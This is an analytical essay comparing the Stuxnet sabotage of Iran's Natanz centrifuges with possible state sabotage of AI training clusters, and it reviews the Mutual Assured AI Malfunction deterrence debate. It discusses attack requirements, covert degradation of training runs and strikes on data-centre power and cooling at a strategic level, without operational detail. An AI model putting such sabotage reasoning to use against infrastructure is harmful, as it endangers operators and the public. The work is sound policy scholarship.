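# Stuxnet as a Template for Sabotaging AI Compute: What It Required, What It Achieved, and What Would Carry Over

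## Natanz, Stuxnet and AI training clusters in outline

Stuxnet was malware that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, between about 2007 and 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Unlike earlier cyberattacks, which had stolen data or disabled other computers, Stuxnet broke machinery, and for a long while the Iranians did not know why their machines were failing. It has become the standard example of how one state might covertly slow another's most sensitive technical programme. Some strategists now argue that a state could degrade a rival's AI training in much the same way, and one proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on that threat being credible.

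### How Natanz enriched uranium

Natural uranium is almost entirely the isotope uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons and splits readily enough to drive a reactor or a bomb. Enrichment raises that share. A typical power reactor needs 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 and a weapon needs 80 to 95 percent, according to *How a Centrifuge Works*, a Federation of American Scientists primer by Oelrich and Barzashka. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by mass.

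To do that, the plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into a rotor, a tube that spins around its long axis. Modern rotors can exceed 60,000 revolutions a minute, with the outer wall moving faster than sound. The spin presses the gas outward with a force that may reach a million times gravity. Molecules containing uranium-238 concentrate slightly more near the wall, and those containing uranium-235 slightly more near the axis. Heating one end of the tube makes the gas circulate along its length, so that slightly enriched gas comes out at one end and slightly depleted gas at the other.

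One centrifuge achieves very little enrichment, so operators link many of them into a cascade. Each stage is a set of centrifuges that process the same gas in parallel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment* describes how the enriched stream moves on to the next machine while the depleted stream returns to the previous one. At the time of Stuxnet, a cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Fresh gas entered at stage 10, which was the widest, with 24 machines. The stages narrowed from there to two machines at one end and four at the other.

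The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and only the piping between them has to change. Oelrich and Barzashka add that fueling a single large power reactor may take ten times as much separating work as making one bomb a year. Other governments therefore worried from the start that a plant Iran described as civilian could have a military use.

Natanz used a poor centrifuge, the IR-1. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), a study of the plant and the malware, traces it to a European design of the late 1960s or early 1970s that the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably, but it tolerated the constant breakage because it mass-produced the centrifuges faster than they failed.

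### What an industrial controller does

A plant with thousands of centrifuges runs on automatic control. An industrial controller, or PLC, is a small dedicated computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a stored program and sets its outputs accordingly, for example to open a valve or hold a motor at a given speed. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, attributes many of the differences between such systems and ordinary computers to the fact that their logic acts directly on the physical world. An error in a controller can therefore wreck equipment such as a pump.

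Engineers write a controller's program on an ordinary Windows computer and then load it onto the device. These computers often have no connection to the internet or even to the site's internal network, according to *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), the main early analysis, from the security company Symantec. Operators rarely see the machinery itself and instead watch control-room screens that show what the controllers report. Anyone who can rewrite a controller's program can therefore change how the equipment behaves and also send the control room readings that look normal. Stuxnet did both at Natanz, where it targeted controllers made by the German company Siemens. One of the larger models could manage the valves and pressure sensors of six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

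### The operation from 2005 to 2012

In November 2004 Iran agreed to suspend its nuclear programme while it negotiated with the European Union. The talks reached an impasse in August 2005, and Iran announced that it would resume the programme, including enrichment at Natanz. The earliest dated trace of Stuxnet is from 3 November 2005, when someone registered the internet addresses of servers that the malware would later contact for updates, and disguised them as an advertising agency's website. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, Symantec's later study of the oldest version yet found, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues take the registration as a sign that the project was already under way. The timestamps inside that version are unreliable, so there is no better evidence for a starting date.

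Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book on the case, gives the fullest chronology of the next steps in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. In early 2006 the operation's planners ran a sabotage test in the United States. They showed the results to President George W. Bush, who authorised the operation once he understood that it could work. The developers updated the code in May 2006, and a Dutch mole installed it on machines in Iran in the autumn of 2007. On 15 November 2007 an unknown person submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood what it was.

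That first version closed valves to build up gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Participants in the operation later told reporters that machines began to fail in 2008. A later version changed the speed of the rotors instead of closing valves. Its timestamp is 22 June 2009, and Falliere and colleagues found that it infected its first known computer about twelve hours later. It spread far more aggressively than the old version, which contained an instruction to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. Two more variants came in March and April 2010.

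VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian security company, found Stuxnet by accident while troubleshooting a client's computer and reported it on 17 June 2010. By late September Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected machines worldwide, about 60 percent of them in Iran, though the only reported physical damage was at Natanz. In November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that hostile software had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges.

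On 1 June 2012, the *New York Times* publicly reported who had carried out the attack and how, describing a classified programme code-named Olympic Games. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a case study for students of the law of war, reprints much of the article. According to the article, the programme began under Bush in 2006, and President Barack Obama accelerated it, ordering the attacks to continue even after the malware had escaped onto the internet.

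The sources disagree about when Iran lost roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The *Times* reports that the attackers knocked out nearly 1,000 within weeks of the malware's exposure in summer 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group whose report D'Ascanio also reprints, found that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010. Morton's *Stuxnet, Flame, and Duqu* puts the number removed by February 2010 at 984, exactly six cascades. The earlier date seems more reliable because it is based on a change at the plant rather than on officials' recollections two years later. Stuxnet's role is still an inference, and Langner cautions that the 2009 problems could in theory have been unrelated to it.

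### The case for American and Israeli authorship

Stuxnet's code does not establish who wrote it, and the *Times* reported that the technical investigations had reached no conclusion about responsibility. McDonald and colleagues found that the early and later versions drew mainly on two software platforms, which differed enough to suggest separate teams of developers. That is consistent with a joint project between two countries, but also with one country using two teams.

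Most of the evidence is testimony. The *Times* relied on participants in the programme. On the day its article appeared, current and former US officials confirmed to the *Washington Post* that the United States and Israel had created Stuxnet. They said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had developed the malware with Israeli help, and that the CIA had provided its legal authority for covert action and worked with the Israelis to get into the plant. All of them spoke anonymously. The White House declined to comment on the details.

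A criminal case later gave this testimony some indirect support. Both newspapers had named General James Cartwright, then head of US Strategic Command, as an early champion of the idea. In October 2016 he pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about classified information he had disclosed to two reporters. The announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, *Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty*, refers only to "a particular country" and does not mention Stuxnet or Iran. The Intercept's *Obama's Pardon of Gen. James Cartwright Is a New Twist* (2017) identifies the subject of the leak as Stuxnet. Obama pardoned Cartwright in January 2017. None of this is an official admission, but it would be hard to explain if the US government had no part in the operation.

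Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) report in *Revealed*, citing intelligence sources, that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service for help in 2004, and that an Iranian engineer whom the Dutch had recruited got inside Natanz. American and Israeli authorship of Stuxnet is about as well established as it could be for an operation that neither government has formally claimed. The details are less reliable, and accounts differ even on how many centrifuges Iran had at the time, with figures ranging from 5,000 to 9,000.

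### A training cluster in 2026

An AI model is a large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets their values. The computer passes a batch of text, code or images through the model, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this step for weeks or months.

Training a leading AI model on a single chip would take too long, so developers use a GPU cluster, which is thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network into one machine. (GPUs, or graphics processors, are the most common AI chips, though Google and Amazon also design their own.) Each chip handles part of the model or the data. The chips have to exchange results at every step before they can continue, so the network is as much a part of the computer as the chips are, and one slow or failed chip can hold up many others.

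Almost all the electricity a cluster draws becomes heat, so its building is an industrial plant, with substations, backup power, pumps and chillers. Industrial controllers run much of this equipment. They belong to the same family of devices as those at Natanz, but they don't control the computation itself.

The calculation depends on a stack of software. The lowest layer consists of programs that operate the chips. The next contains libraries that move data between chips, the third contains general frameworks for building models, and the top layer is the developer's own training code. Since hardware on this scale fails often, the training code regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current model and whatever else the system needs to resume. After a failure, engineers replace or bypass the faulty part and restart from the last checkpoint, losing only the work done since. At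 Natanz, a shattered rotor was scrap, but the uranium it had already enriched stayed enriched.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of the largest AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks them by the power available to their computing hardware. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site is first in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

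Ranking the sites by computing capacity gives a different order. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by this measure and estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent as much capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies over a million for Colossus 2. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 by Epoch AI's estimate. Horinger now has about as much computing capacity as the world's largest site had a little over two years ago.

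Operators can divide a data centre among many jobs and customers, so the building's power is only an upper limit on what any one training run there uses.

### The question and the four requirements

In February 2011, more than a year before the *Times* published its account, Falliere and colleagues listed what Stuxnet would have required. They worked backwards from the code and called the result speculation. They reasoned that the attackers would have needed the plant's design documents, because engineers configure every controller differently. The attackers would also have needed malware written for that one configuration, a copy of the plant's control equipment to test it on, and someone to carry it to computers that weren't connected to any outside network.

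Later press accounts support the finding that Stuxnet required intelligence, rehearsal, target-specific code and delivery. A comparison between Natanz and a GPU cluster has to begin with these four requirements. A state that met them all would still have to consider how much time the sabotage would gain and whether international law would treat it as a use of force.

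## The case that AI projects could be disabled as Natanz was

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear would lead states to disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. A state that alone had superintelligence might dominate every other state, or might lose control of the AI, and its rivals would have reason to fear both. Every state with an ambitious AI project would face the same threat of sabotage, so each would have a reason to hold back. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either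 side would have brought about its own ruin by launching a nuclear attack.

### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures. The first is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and where it is vulnerable. The next is covert sabotage. Insiders might tamper with the project, or hackers might quietly degrade the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "akin to Stuxnet".

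The main similarity is the victim's confusion. A developer whose model performed poorly after months of training might blame its own methods, much as the engineers at Natanz struggled to work out what was wrong with their centrifuges. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which would help an attacker hide the sabotage. But they make the comparison only briefly and do not estimate such an operation's cost or preparation time.

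If covert methods proved too weak, a state could turn to overt cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The victim would notice at once but would still lose time. These attacks are technically closer to Stuxnet than the covert ones are, because they could go through industrial controllers. The next steps in escalation are physical attacks on data centres, which the paper calls "likely unnecessary", and then a wider conflict.

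If one step on the ladder fails, a state can try the next. A state that failed to spoil a training run covertly could still try to cut the power. Evidence that covert sabotage is difficult would therefore weaken the comparison with Stuxnet more than it would weaken MAIM.

### Why a defender might not be able to prevent it

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying data centres to protect them would add years to construction and use money that would otherwise buy chips, and that sites above ground have no dependable defence against the fastest missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that most labs have remarkably lax security by the standards of a well-resourced state, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A developer could correct some of these weaknesses, but only slowly, and it would lose ground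 to competitors meanwhile.

These reasons apply to different kinds of attack. A data centre's size and heat expose it to missiles but have little effect on whether a hacker could corrupt a training run unnoticed. Lax security would help the hacker, but it is probably the weakness that a determined government could reduce soonest.

Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider a similar regime, which they call "Threat of Sabotage", in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They think it may come about by default if sabotage is easy enough. As precedents they cite the cyberattacks on Iran, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme. They say states would need to be able to see into one another's projects and disrupt them within the "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly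 beyond the permitted level of capability. Security at the leading projects would also have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let foreign intelligence services in. Nobody has shown that a lab could keep its security within that narrow range.

### Replies to the critics

MAIM has drawn much criticism. Lonergan (2025) presents it as an example of the hype about military AI in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Hendrycks and Khoja respond mainly to critics who accept that the stakes could be high but doubt that the threat would work.

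Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence stable, such as reliable retaliation and the ability to tell who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. In their account, a state would disrupt a rival's project because the project was threatening, and the disruption would work even if the victim could not tell who was responsible. They compare this to America's continuing effort to preempt Iran's nuclear development. By the time they wrote, in September 2025, that effort had moved well beyond malware, and American forces had struck Natanz and two other nuclear sites in June. The comparison supports the idea of an escalation ladder, but it also suggests that covert sabotage was not enough to stop Iran's program.

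Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues further object that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on and take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against such a state, because it would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose less provocative methods. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, other states would also have clearer evidence of its intentions. This is a reasonable answer, but it supports only the weaker claim that the threat would slow a bid for dominance rather than prevent it.

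Critics have also asked what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name one trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. The researcher David Abecassis objects that this process might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier triggers if they had better means of inspection. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that rivals could see enough of each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but they regard this as a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Even if they are right, a saboteur would still need to know what to attack.

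### Kello's cyber revolution

Well before MAIM, some scholars and engineers had concluded from Stuxnet that conflict between states had changed. In *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, Kello (2013) argued that cyberweapons were widening the range of harm that states could do to one another short of war, and that international security scholars had neglected these weapons. In *The Shape of the Cyber Danger*, a policy brief for the journal International Security the following year, he cited Natanz as proof that code could damage physical equipment. He wrote that the operation had achieved some of the tactical results of a conventional strike with less risk of a regional war.

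Kello also thought that the attacker had a lasting advantage. An attacker needs to understand only its chosen route, while the defender must protect the whole network against undiscovered flaws. Malicious code can stay hidden in a system for a long time, and components from foreign suppliers may arrive already compromised. Much of this seems to apply to a GPU cluster, which has many layers of software and a long international supply chain.

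He acknowledged in the brief that high-impact operations are expensive, which limits what weak states and private groups can gain from them. He also made clear in the article's introduction, which Goldsmith (2013) reprinted on the website Lawfare, that he did not think war itself had fundamentally changed. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters from 2014, the political scientist Jon Lindsay asked why there had been so few major cyberattacks if attackers had such an advantage. Kello answered that fear of retaliation might be holding states back, as it does with nuclear weapons. That is possible, but attacks would also be rare if the weapons were difficult to use.

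In the same letter, Kello granted that cyberweapons are poor tools of coercion. This matters for MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage to change a rival's behaviour. Its proponents can reply that a state able to disable a project does not need to persuade anyone. But then they have to show that the sabotage would work, since fear of it would not be enough to disable a project.

### Langner's case for cheaper copies

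Langner argued that later attacks would not need the state resources that Stuxnet had needed for intelligence, infiltration and, above all, testing. He thought the testing must have involved a working cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride. Natanz was unique, he argued, but power stations, substations and chemical plants use standard control systems from a few suppliers, often in nearly identical configurations. An attacker could hire an engineer who knows one such plant and apply much of that knowledge to others.

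Standardisation also lets an attacker reuse the same work against many targets. Langner observed that disabling one power station does little to a national grid, whereas a modest attack on many at once might bring it down. Programmers could eventually package the techniques as tools for people with much less skill. He also pointed out that Stuxnet had manipulated the controllers through legitimate product features, which suppliers do not remove as quickly as they would a bug. He estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost had gone into hiding the attack, so a copycat who didn't mind discovery could save most of that.

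For AI, this argument is strongest for the building, because knowledge of the cooling and power equipment at one site may well carry over to another. It is weaker for training software, which is only partly standardised because each developer adds its own code. Only an attacker willing to be noticed could save on concealment. Someone who wanted to spoil a training run over several months without the developer realising would still have to pay for concealment, which Langner thought cost the most. His argument therefore makes overt attacks look cheaper, but does little to show that the covert kind Hendrycks and colleagues compare to Stuxnet would be.

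### The argument in numbered premises

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reduces the argument for MAIM to three claims and two conclusions. Testing the comparison with Stuxnet requires a longer list of claims, because an operation could fail at any of several practical stages.

1. A state can learn enough about a rival's AI project to know what to attack and when. The intelligence effort behind Stuxnet gives an idea of how much "enough" might be.
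2. It can build an attack that works on that target, at a cost it is willing to bear. This depends on how closely the code must fit one installation and how much rehearsal it needs.
3. It can get the attack into the rival's systems. Natanz is a useful precedent because its controllers had no connection to the internet.
4. If the attack is to remain covert, the developer will mistake the damage for ordinary faults or for its own errors. Failure records from large GPU clusters show how much cover such faults provide.
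5. The rival will lose enough time to matter. The relevant evidence is Iran's enrichment output during the attack and, for AI, how quickly developers recover from failures.
6. The rival cannot protect itself without falling seriously behind. Stuxnet offers less guidance here, since Iran was not in a close technological race with its attackers.
7. The attack will not provoke a response that costs the attacker more than it gained. This turns partly on whether the victim could lawfully treat the sabotage as a use of force or an armed attack.

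If all seven hold, a state could disable a rival's AI project and disable it again when the rival rebuilt it. The first five would be enough for a single covert operation, as long as nobody traced it. Deterrence also requires the rival to believe in the threat beforehand. Lindsay objects that a state can't easily advertise a cyberweapon, because a victim who learns of the flaw it exploits can repair it.

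### What the proponents concede

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing how states are likely to behave, not calling for attacks. They accept that the standoff would be temporary and would depend on rational leaders. It would also need upkeep, including a clear understanding of which actions would bring which response. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would last for some years, until states could move to a more stable arrangement with inspections. They also acknowledge that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, which would make an attack harder to justify.

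To maintain MAIM, states should also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Governments may not want to follow that advice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a clear strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI systems a significant gap in US policy. Its proposals include commitments to respond to such attacks with measures like economic sanctions. A country that adopted them would be trying to protect its own projects from the attacks MAIM relies on.

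Barnett and Scher also ask whether a state could keep sabotaging AI projects, since each attack may expose a method and prompt the victim to strengthen its defences, until no usable methods remain. They note that if a dangerous capability required only a little further training of an existing model, other states might have no warning of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes large, conspicuous data centres, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread across many sites will eventually make such centres unnecessary for advancing beyond today's frontier.

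## The case that Stuxnet showed how limited cyber weapons are

The political scientist Jon Lindsay drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the Natanz attack to Kello and Langner, who expected more attacks like it. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), he examined what he called the Cyber Revolution thesis, which he considered influential but largely untested. Supporters of the thesis believed that the internet gives militarily weak actors an advantage over strong ones, that attack is becoming easier and defence harder, and that an attacker's anonymity undermines deterrence. Lindsay argued that the facts of Stuxnet support the reverse of all three claims.

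### Lindsay's three reversals

Two of the world's most capable intelligence powers were the first to break machinery in another country with a cyber weapon, and they did it to a weaker opponent. If cyber weapons favoured the weak, one might have expected a weak state or a private group to do it first. Lindsay concluded that cyber capabilities can marginally increase the power of the strong over the weak. In an exchange of letters with Kello, he added that the reported budget left out the expertise and infrastructure that the NSA, the CIA and Mossad already had.

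Stuxnet is a single case, so it can't show that weaker states gain nothing from cyber weapons. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) reports that Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 with malware called Shamoon and destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers. But wiping office computers is much simpler than making centrifuges fail without explanation.

Lindsay argued that turning malware into a working weapon is so complex that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than most people assume. The attackers spent years on planning and reconnaissance. Their payload might have caused a catastrophic breakdown but instead wore the plant down, which Lindsay took as a sign that they feared discovery. Yet Iran's defences were poor, with default passwords in use and publicly known software flaws left unfixed. After the discovery, security experts around the world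 gave Iran free analysis and repairs.

Iran was careless and did little to defend the plant, so most of the attackers' difficulties must have come from the plant itself and from their own need for secrecy. A more careful operator could easily have added to those difficulties, which supports Lindsay's argument. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, a later article in *International Security*, also uses a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet to argue against a general advantage for the attacker.

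Lindsay also argued that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact, because a state that didn't fear the consequences could simply bomb the plant instead of choosing something quieter and more limited. Aanonsen's account of the American decision fits this argument. After Iraq, the Bush administration thought another conventional attack was politically untenable, but Israel was pressing to strike Natanz and negotiations might fail. Bush reportedly told his staff that he needed a third option.

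The United States and China also have strong reasons to avoid open attacks on each other. If Lindsay is right, they might plausibly try covert sabotage of AI projects, but the same caution would tend to keep the sabotage small.

### Gartzke on temporary damage

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke, who has often worked with Lindsay, argued that writers on cyberwar focus on what attackers could do and neglect whether they would benefit. He considered most of the damage these writers imagine to be temporary, since engineers can get a power grid or an airport working again fairly quickly. Nothing the victim does later can recover what it lost in the meantime, so those losses should have little effect on its policy. The attacker benefits only if it uses the interval to do something lasting, usually with military force. Otherwise the victim repairs the damage and becomes more vigilant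 and probably more hostile.

Gartzke illustrated this with Pearl Harbor. Japan attacked in 1941 to gain time to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia and fortify its conquests. He imagined instead that its bombs could only disable American ships for hours, days or weeks. Japan would then have started a total war for almost no benefit, unless it could immediately invade the American mainland.

Threatening a cyberattack is also difficult. Cyber capabilities lose their value once revealed, as Lindsay also argued, so Gartzke calls them "use and lose". Stealth aircraft, by contrast, remained useful after the United States revealed them, because other countries were slow to find countermeasures. Anonymity is another problem, because a victim can't make concessions to an attacker it can't identify, and anyone might claim responsibility. Sabotaging a training run might slow a rival, but sabotage that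 stayed secret could not persuade the rival to stop.

Gartzke thought American superiority in conventional and nuclear forces had made Stuxnet more effective. He wrote that the situation would have been very different if Iran had been able to respond with aggressive military action. China is much better able to respond that way than Iran was, and an American or Chinese saboteur would have to take that into account.

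His argument about temporary damage fits blackouts better than it fits Natanz, where the malware wrecked machines that Iran then had to replace. He also allows an exception for an attacker that finds some other way to weaken its enemy permanently. In a technological race, the attacker might use its rival's delay to advance its own research, without following up with military force.

### Rid on sabotage and war

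Thomas Rid, another political scientist, objected to calling cyberattacks "war". In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article and 2013 book, he argued that an act of war has to be potentially lethal, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose. He wrote that no known cyberattack had met that standard, and that politically motivated attacks were sabotage, espionage or subversion. Stuxnet was sabotage that broke equipment and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody.

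Rid's doubts were also practical. According to the LSE review of his book, he thought attacking industrial control systems was the most likely way for a computer to cause physical harm, but that their complexity and improving defences made such attacks extremely difficult. The reviewer found it hard to tell exactly what Rid was arguing against. Gartzke thought the definition of war risked becoming purely academic, because cyber conflict could replace war without meeting that definition if it served the same purpose.

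For AI, the practical point matters more than the definition. MAIM's proponents already call their covert option sabotage, so they can accept Rid's definition, but they still need the sabotage to work.

### Maschmeyer's trilemma

In 2021 Lennart Maschmeyer gave a more general explanation of why such operations disappoint. Aanonsen summarises his "subversive trilemma" as a trade-off between speed, intensity (how much harm an operation does) and control (the attacker's ability to limit the effects to those it intended). Improving one tends to make the other two worse. Hackers need time to understand a system that someone else built and runs. If they hurry, they are more likely to make mistakes, and if they do more harm, they are more likely to attract attention. Maschmeyer expected most operations to be too slow, too weak or too unreliable to be of much strategic use.

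Stuxnet's planners gave up speed for a fair amount of intensity, though most of the plant survived. About four years passed between the first trace of the project and Iran's removal of the centrifuges.

The attackers lost control of where the later versions of Stuxnet spread but largely kept control of what the code damaged. The wider spread also led to Stuxnet's discovery. In 2022 Maschmeyer added secrecy to his model as a fourth quality that conflicts with the others, and Stuxnet illustrates that conflict well.

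Jason Healey, a specialist in cyber conflict, accepted that these difficulties are real but thought Maschmeyer had underestimated what states could do. As Aanonsen reports, Healey pointed out that one operation can hit many systems, that the effects of repeated operations add up, and that technology changes. He also suggested that cyber operations had looked mild because states had been unwilling to take bigger risks, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine might change that.

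Both parts of this reply matter for AI. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to dominate it permanently would have far more reason to take risks than Stuxnet's planners had. AI systems that can hack on their own should also shorten some of the slow work that Maschmeyer describes. But they would help defenders too, and an attacker skilled at finding software flaws would still need to learn how a particular developer's training run is supposed to behave.

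### Where Lindsay and Kello each score

In an exchange of letters published in 2014, Lindsay accused Kello of technological determinism, the belief that a new technology dictates how states behave. Kello's article had said that British commanders in 1914 failed to see that the torpedo boat had made their great surface ships obsolete. Lindsay pointed out that the Royal Navy had adapted with searchlights, small guns and thicker armour, and that the torpedo boat became obsolete instead. Lindsay was right about the history, and Kello did not defend the example. But the charge of determinism went too far, as Kello showed by quoting his article, which had put the owner of a weapon, and the owner's purposes, ahead of the weapon itself.

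Kello and Lindsay then disagreed about the cost of defence, which Kello had called enormous. Lindsay replied that Iran had spent nothing like that and had neglected cheap precautions. Kello did not address those details but listed attacks that had done progressively more harm, from the disruption of Estonia's banks and government to Stuxnet and Shamoon. Lindsay's argument is stronger. Kello's list is good evidence that cyberattacks can be harmful, which Lindsay had not denied, but it doesn't show that attack is cheaper than defence.

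Lindsay compared cyber weapons to box cutters to explain why so much possible harm never happens. Box cutters are everywhere, but they became lethal on 11 September 2001 because terrorists had a motive to use them. Kello objected that airliners, not knives, killed people that day, and that a cyberattack can do far more damage than a blade. He was right that the comparison was poor, but Lindsay's point about motive still holds. It also applies to AI, because a government that is able to damage a data centre may see no benefit in doing so.

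Kello's argument was stronger on accidents and private groups, dangers that Lindsay had said little about. Kello argued that even cautious states could stumble into a crisis, for example by mistaking spying for preparation for an attack. Estonian officials had considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause during the 2007 attacks, which he attributed to unconventional players. Stuxnet is weak evidence for his worry about private groups, though, because governments planned it over several years.

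Kello and Lindsay disagreed about where the weakness at Natanz lay. Kello had written of flaws in the industrial controllers, but Lindsay pointed out that the flaws that let Stuxnet spread were in Windows and Siemens software. Kello conceded this but said it missed the point, because the controllers depended on the computers engineers used to program them and couldn't detect a threat that came from there. He cited Langner's advice that the plant could have kept a separate record of the controllers' programs and checked them against it. Lindsay was correct about the flaws, but Kello's observation is more useful to anyone protecting a GPU cluster, where the chips also depend on layers of software that they can't check for themselves.

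Lindsay also complained that Kello had ignored research by sceptics, including a study of cyberattacks between rival states from 2001 to 2011, which found that they had shown restraint. Kello admitted the omissions but replied that those works had barely touched on the theory of international relations. Lindsay has the stronger argument here, although it has little bearing on Stuxnet.

Kello and Lindsay were closer on the main issue than their tone suggests. Kello had warned about harm that falls between war and peace. Lindsay replied that cyber operations are common there because they are of little use on their own for conquest or coercion. Kello was willing to grant the part about coercion. Both therefore expected most cyber operations to stay below the level of war, a category that would include covert sabotage of an AI project.

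### How the debate and Lindsay's own view developed

In work first published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Aanonsen argues that the "strategic relevance" of operations like Stuxnet is partly a product of the debate about them, without taking sides on whether they are useful. Scholars and officials form beliefs about what such operations can do, and governments then build capabilities and make policy based on those beliefs. Research on cyberwar was at its height shortly after Stuxnet. Interest in cyber deterrence fell abruptly after 2016, when Russian interference in the American election drew attention to a different kind of operation. Dunn Cavelty, however, writing in *Military and Strategic Affairs*, thought that ideas about the cyber threat had been fairly stable since the late 1990s and that Stuxnet had not changed them substantially.

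The idea that a cyber operation could replace a military strike did take hold. In 2019 US Cyber Command attacked Iranian missile control systems on the same day that President Donald Trump rejected a conventional attack. Some scholars see both that operation and Stuxnet as ways of releasing pressure without escalation. Aanonsen warns against assuming that cyber operations generally have this effect, because it depended on the political situation and on what each side knew. The warning applies to the MAIM literature, which uses a single operation against a uranium plant as a model for AI sabotage, which no state is known to have attempted.

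Lindsay's later work focuses more on intelligence than on cyber operations as weapons. Lindsay's *Publications* include a 2015 article with Gartzke on deception in cyberspace and a 2021 article that treats cyber conflict as a large-scale intelligence problem. *Age of Deception* (Lindsay, 2025) argues that widespread trust in shared digital systems makes espionage and subversion possible, and that success depends less on sophisticated technology than on political context. In the title of the book's Stuxnet chapter, Lindsay reinterprets the operation as "secret diplomacy". People in the US military have long disagreed about whether cyber operations are a form of intelligence or a form of warfare. In *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, a review of the book, Healey (2026) recalls facing this dispute at the Pentagon in 1998.

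In the book, Lindsay still doubts the attacker's advantage, but for a different reason. Lindsay argues that complex digital systems offer more opportunities for deception, but also make it easier for attackers to deceive themselves or be deceived by defenders. This could be a serious problem for someone sabotaging a training run. At Natanz, international inspectors could count the centrifuges and publish the results. A state that sabotaged a rival's AI model might have no comparable evidence of whether it had worked.

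### Doubts about sabotaging AI

Critics of MAIM have raised similar doubts about reliability. Wildeford and Delaney point out that attacks on AI projects are still theoretical, whereas nuclear weapons are very likely to cause devastation. The victim could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training run to another one. It could also put data centres underground, or spread training over many sites so that no single attack would stop it. An attacker that isn't confident of success can't make a very credible threat, and the victim could add to the uncertainty by hiding how far its project has got.

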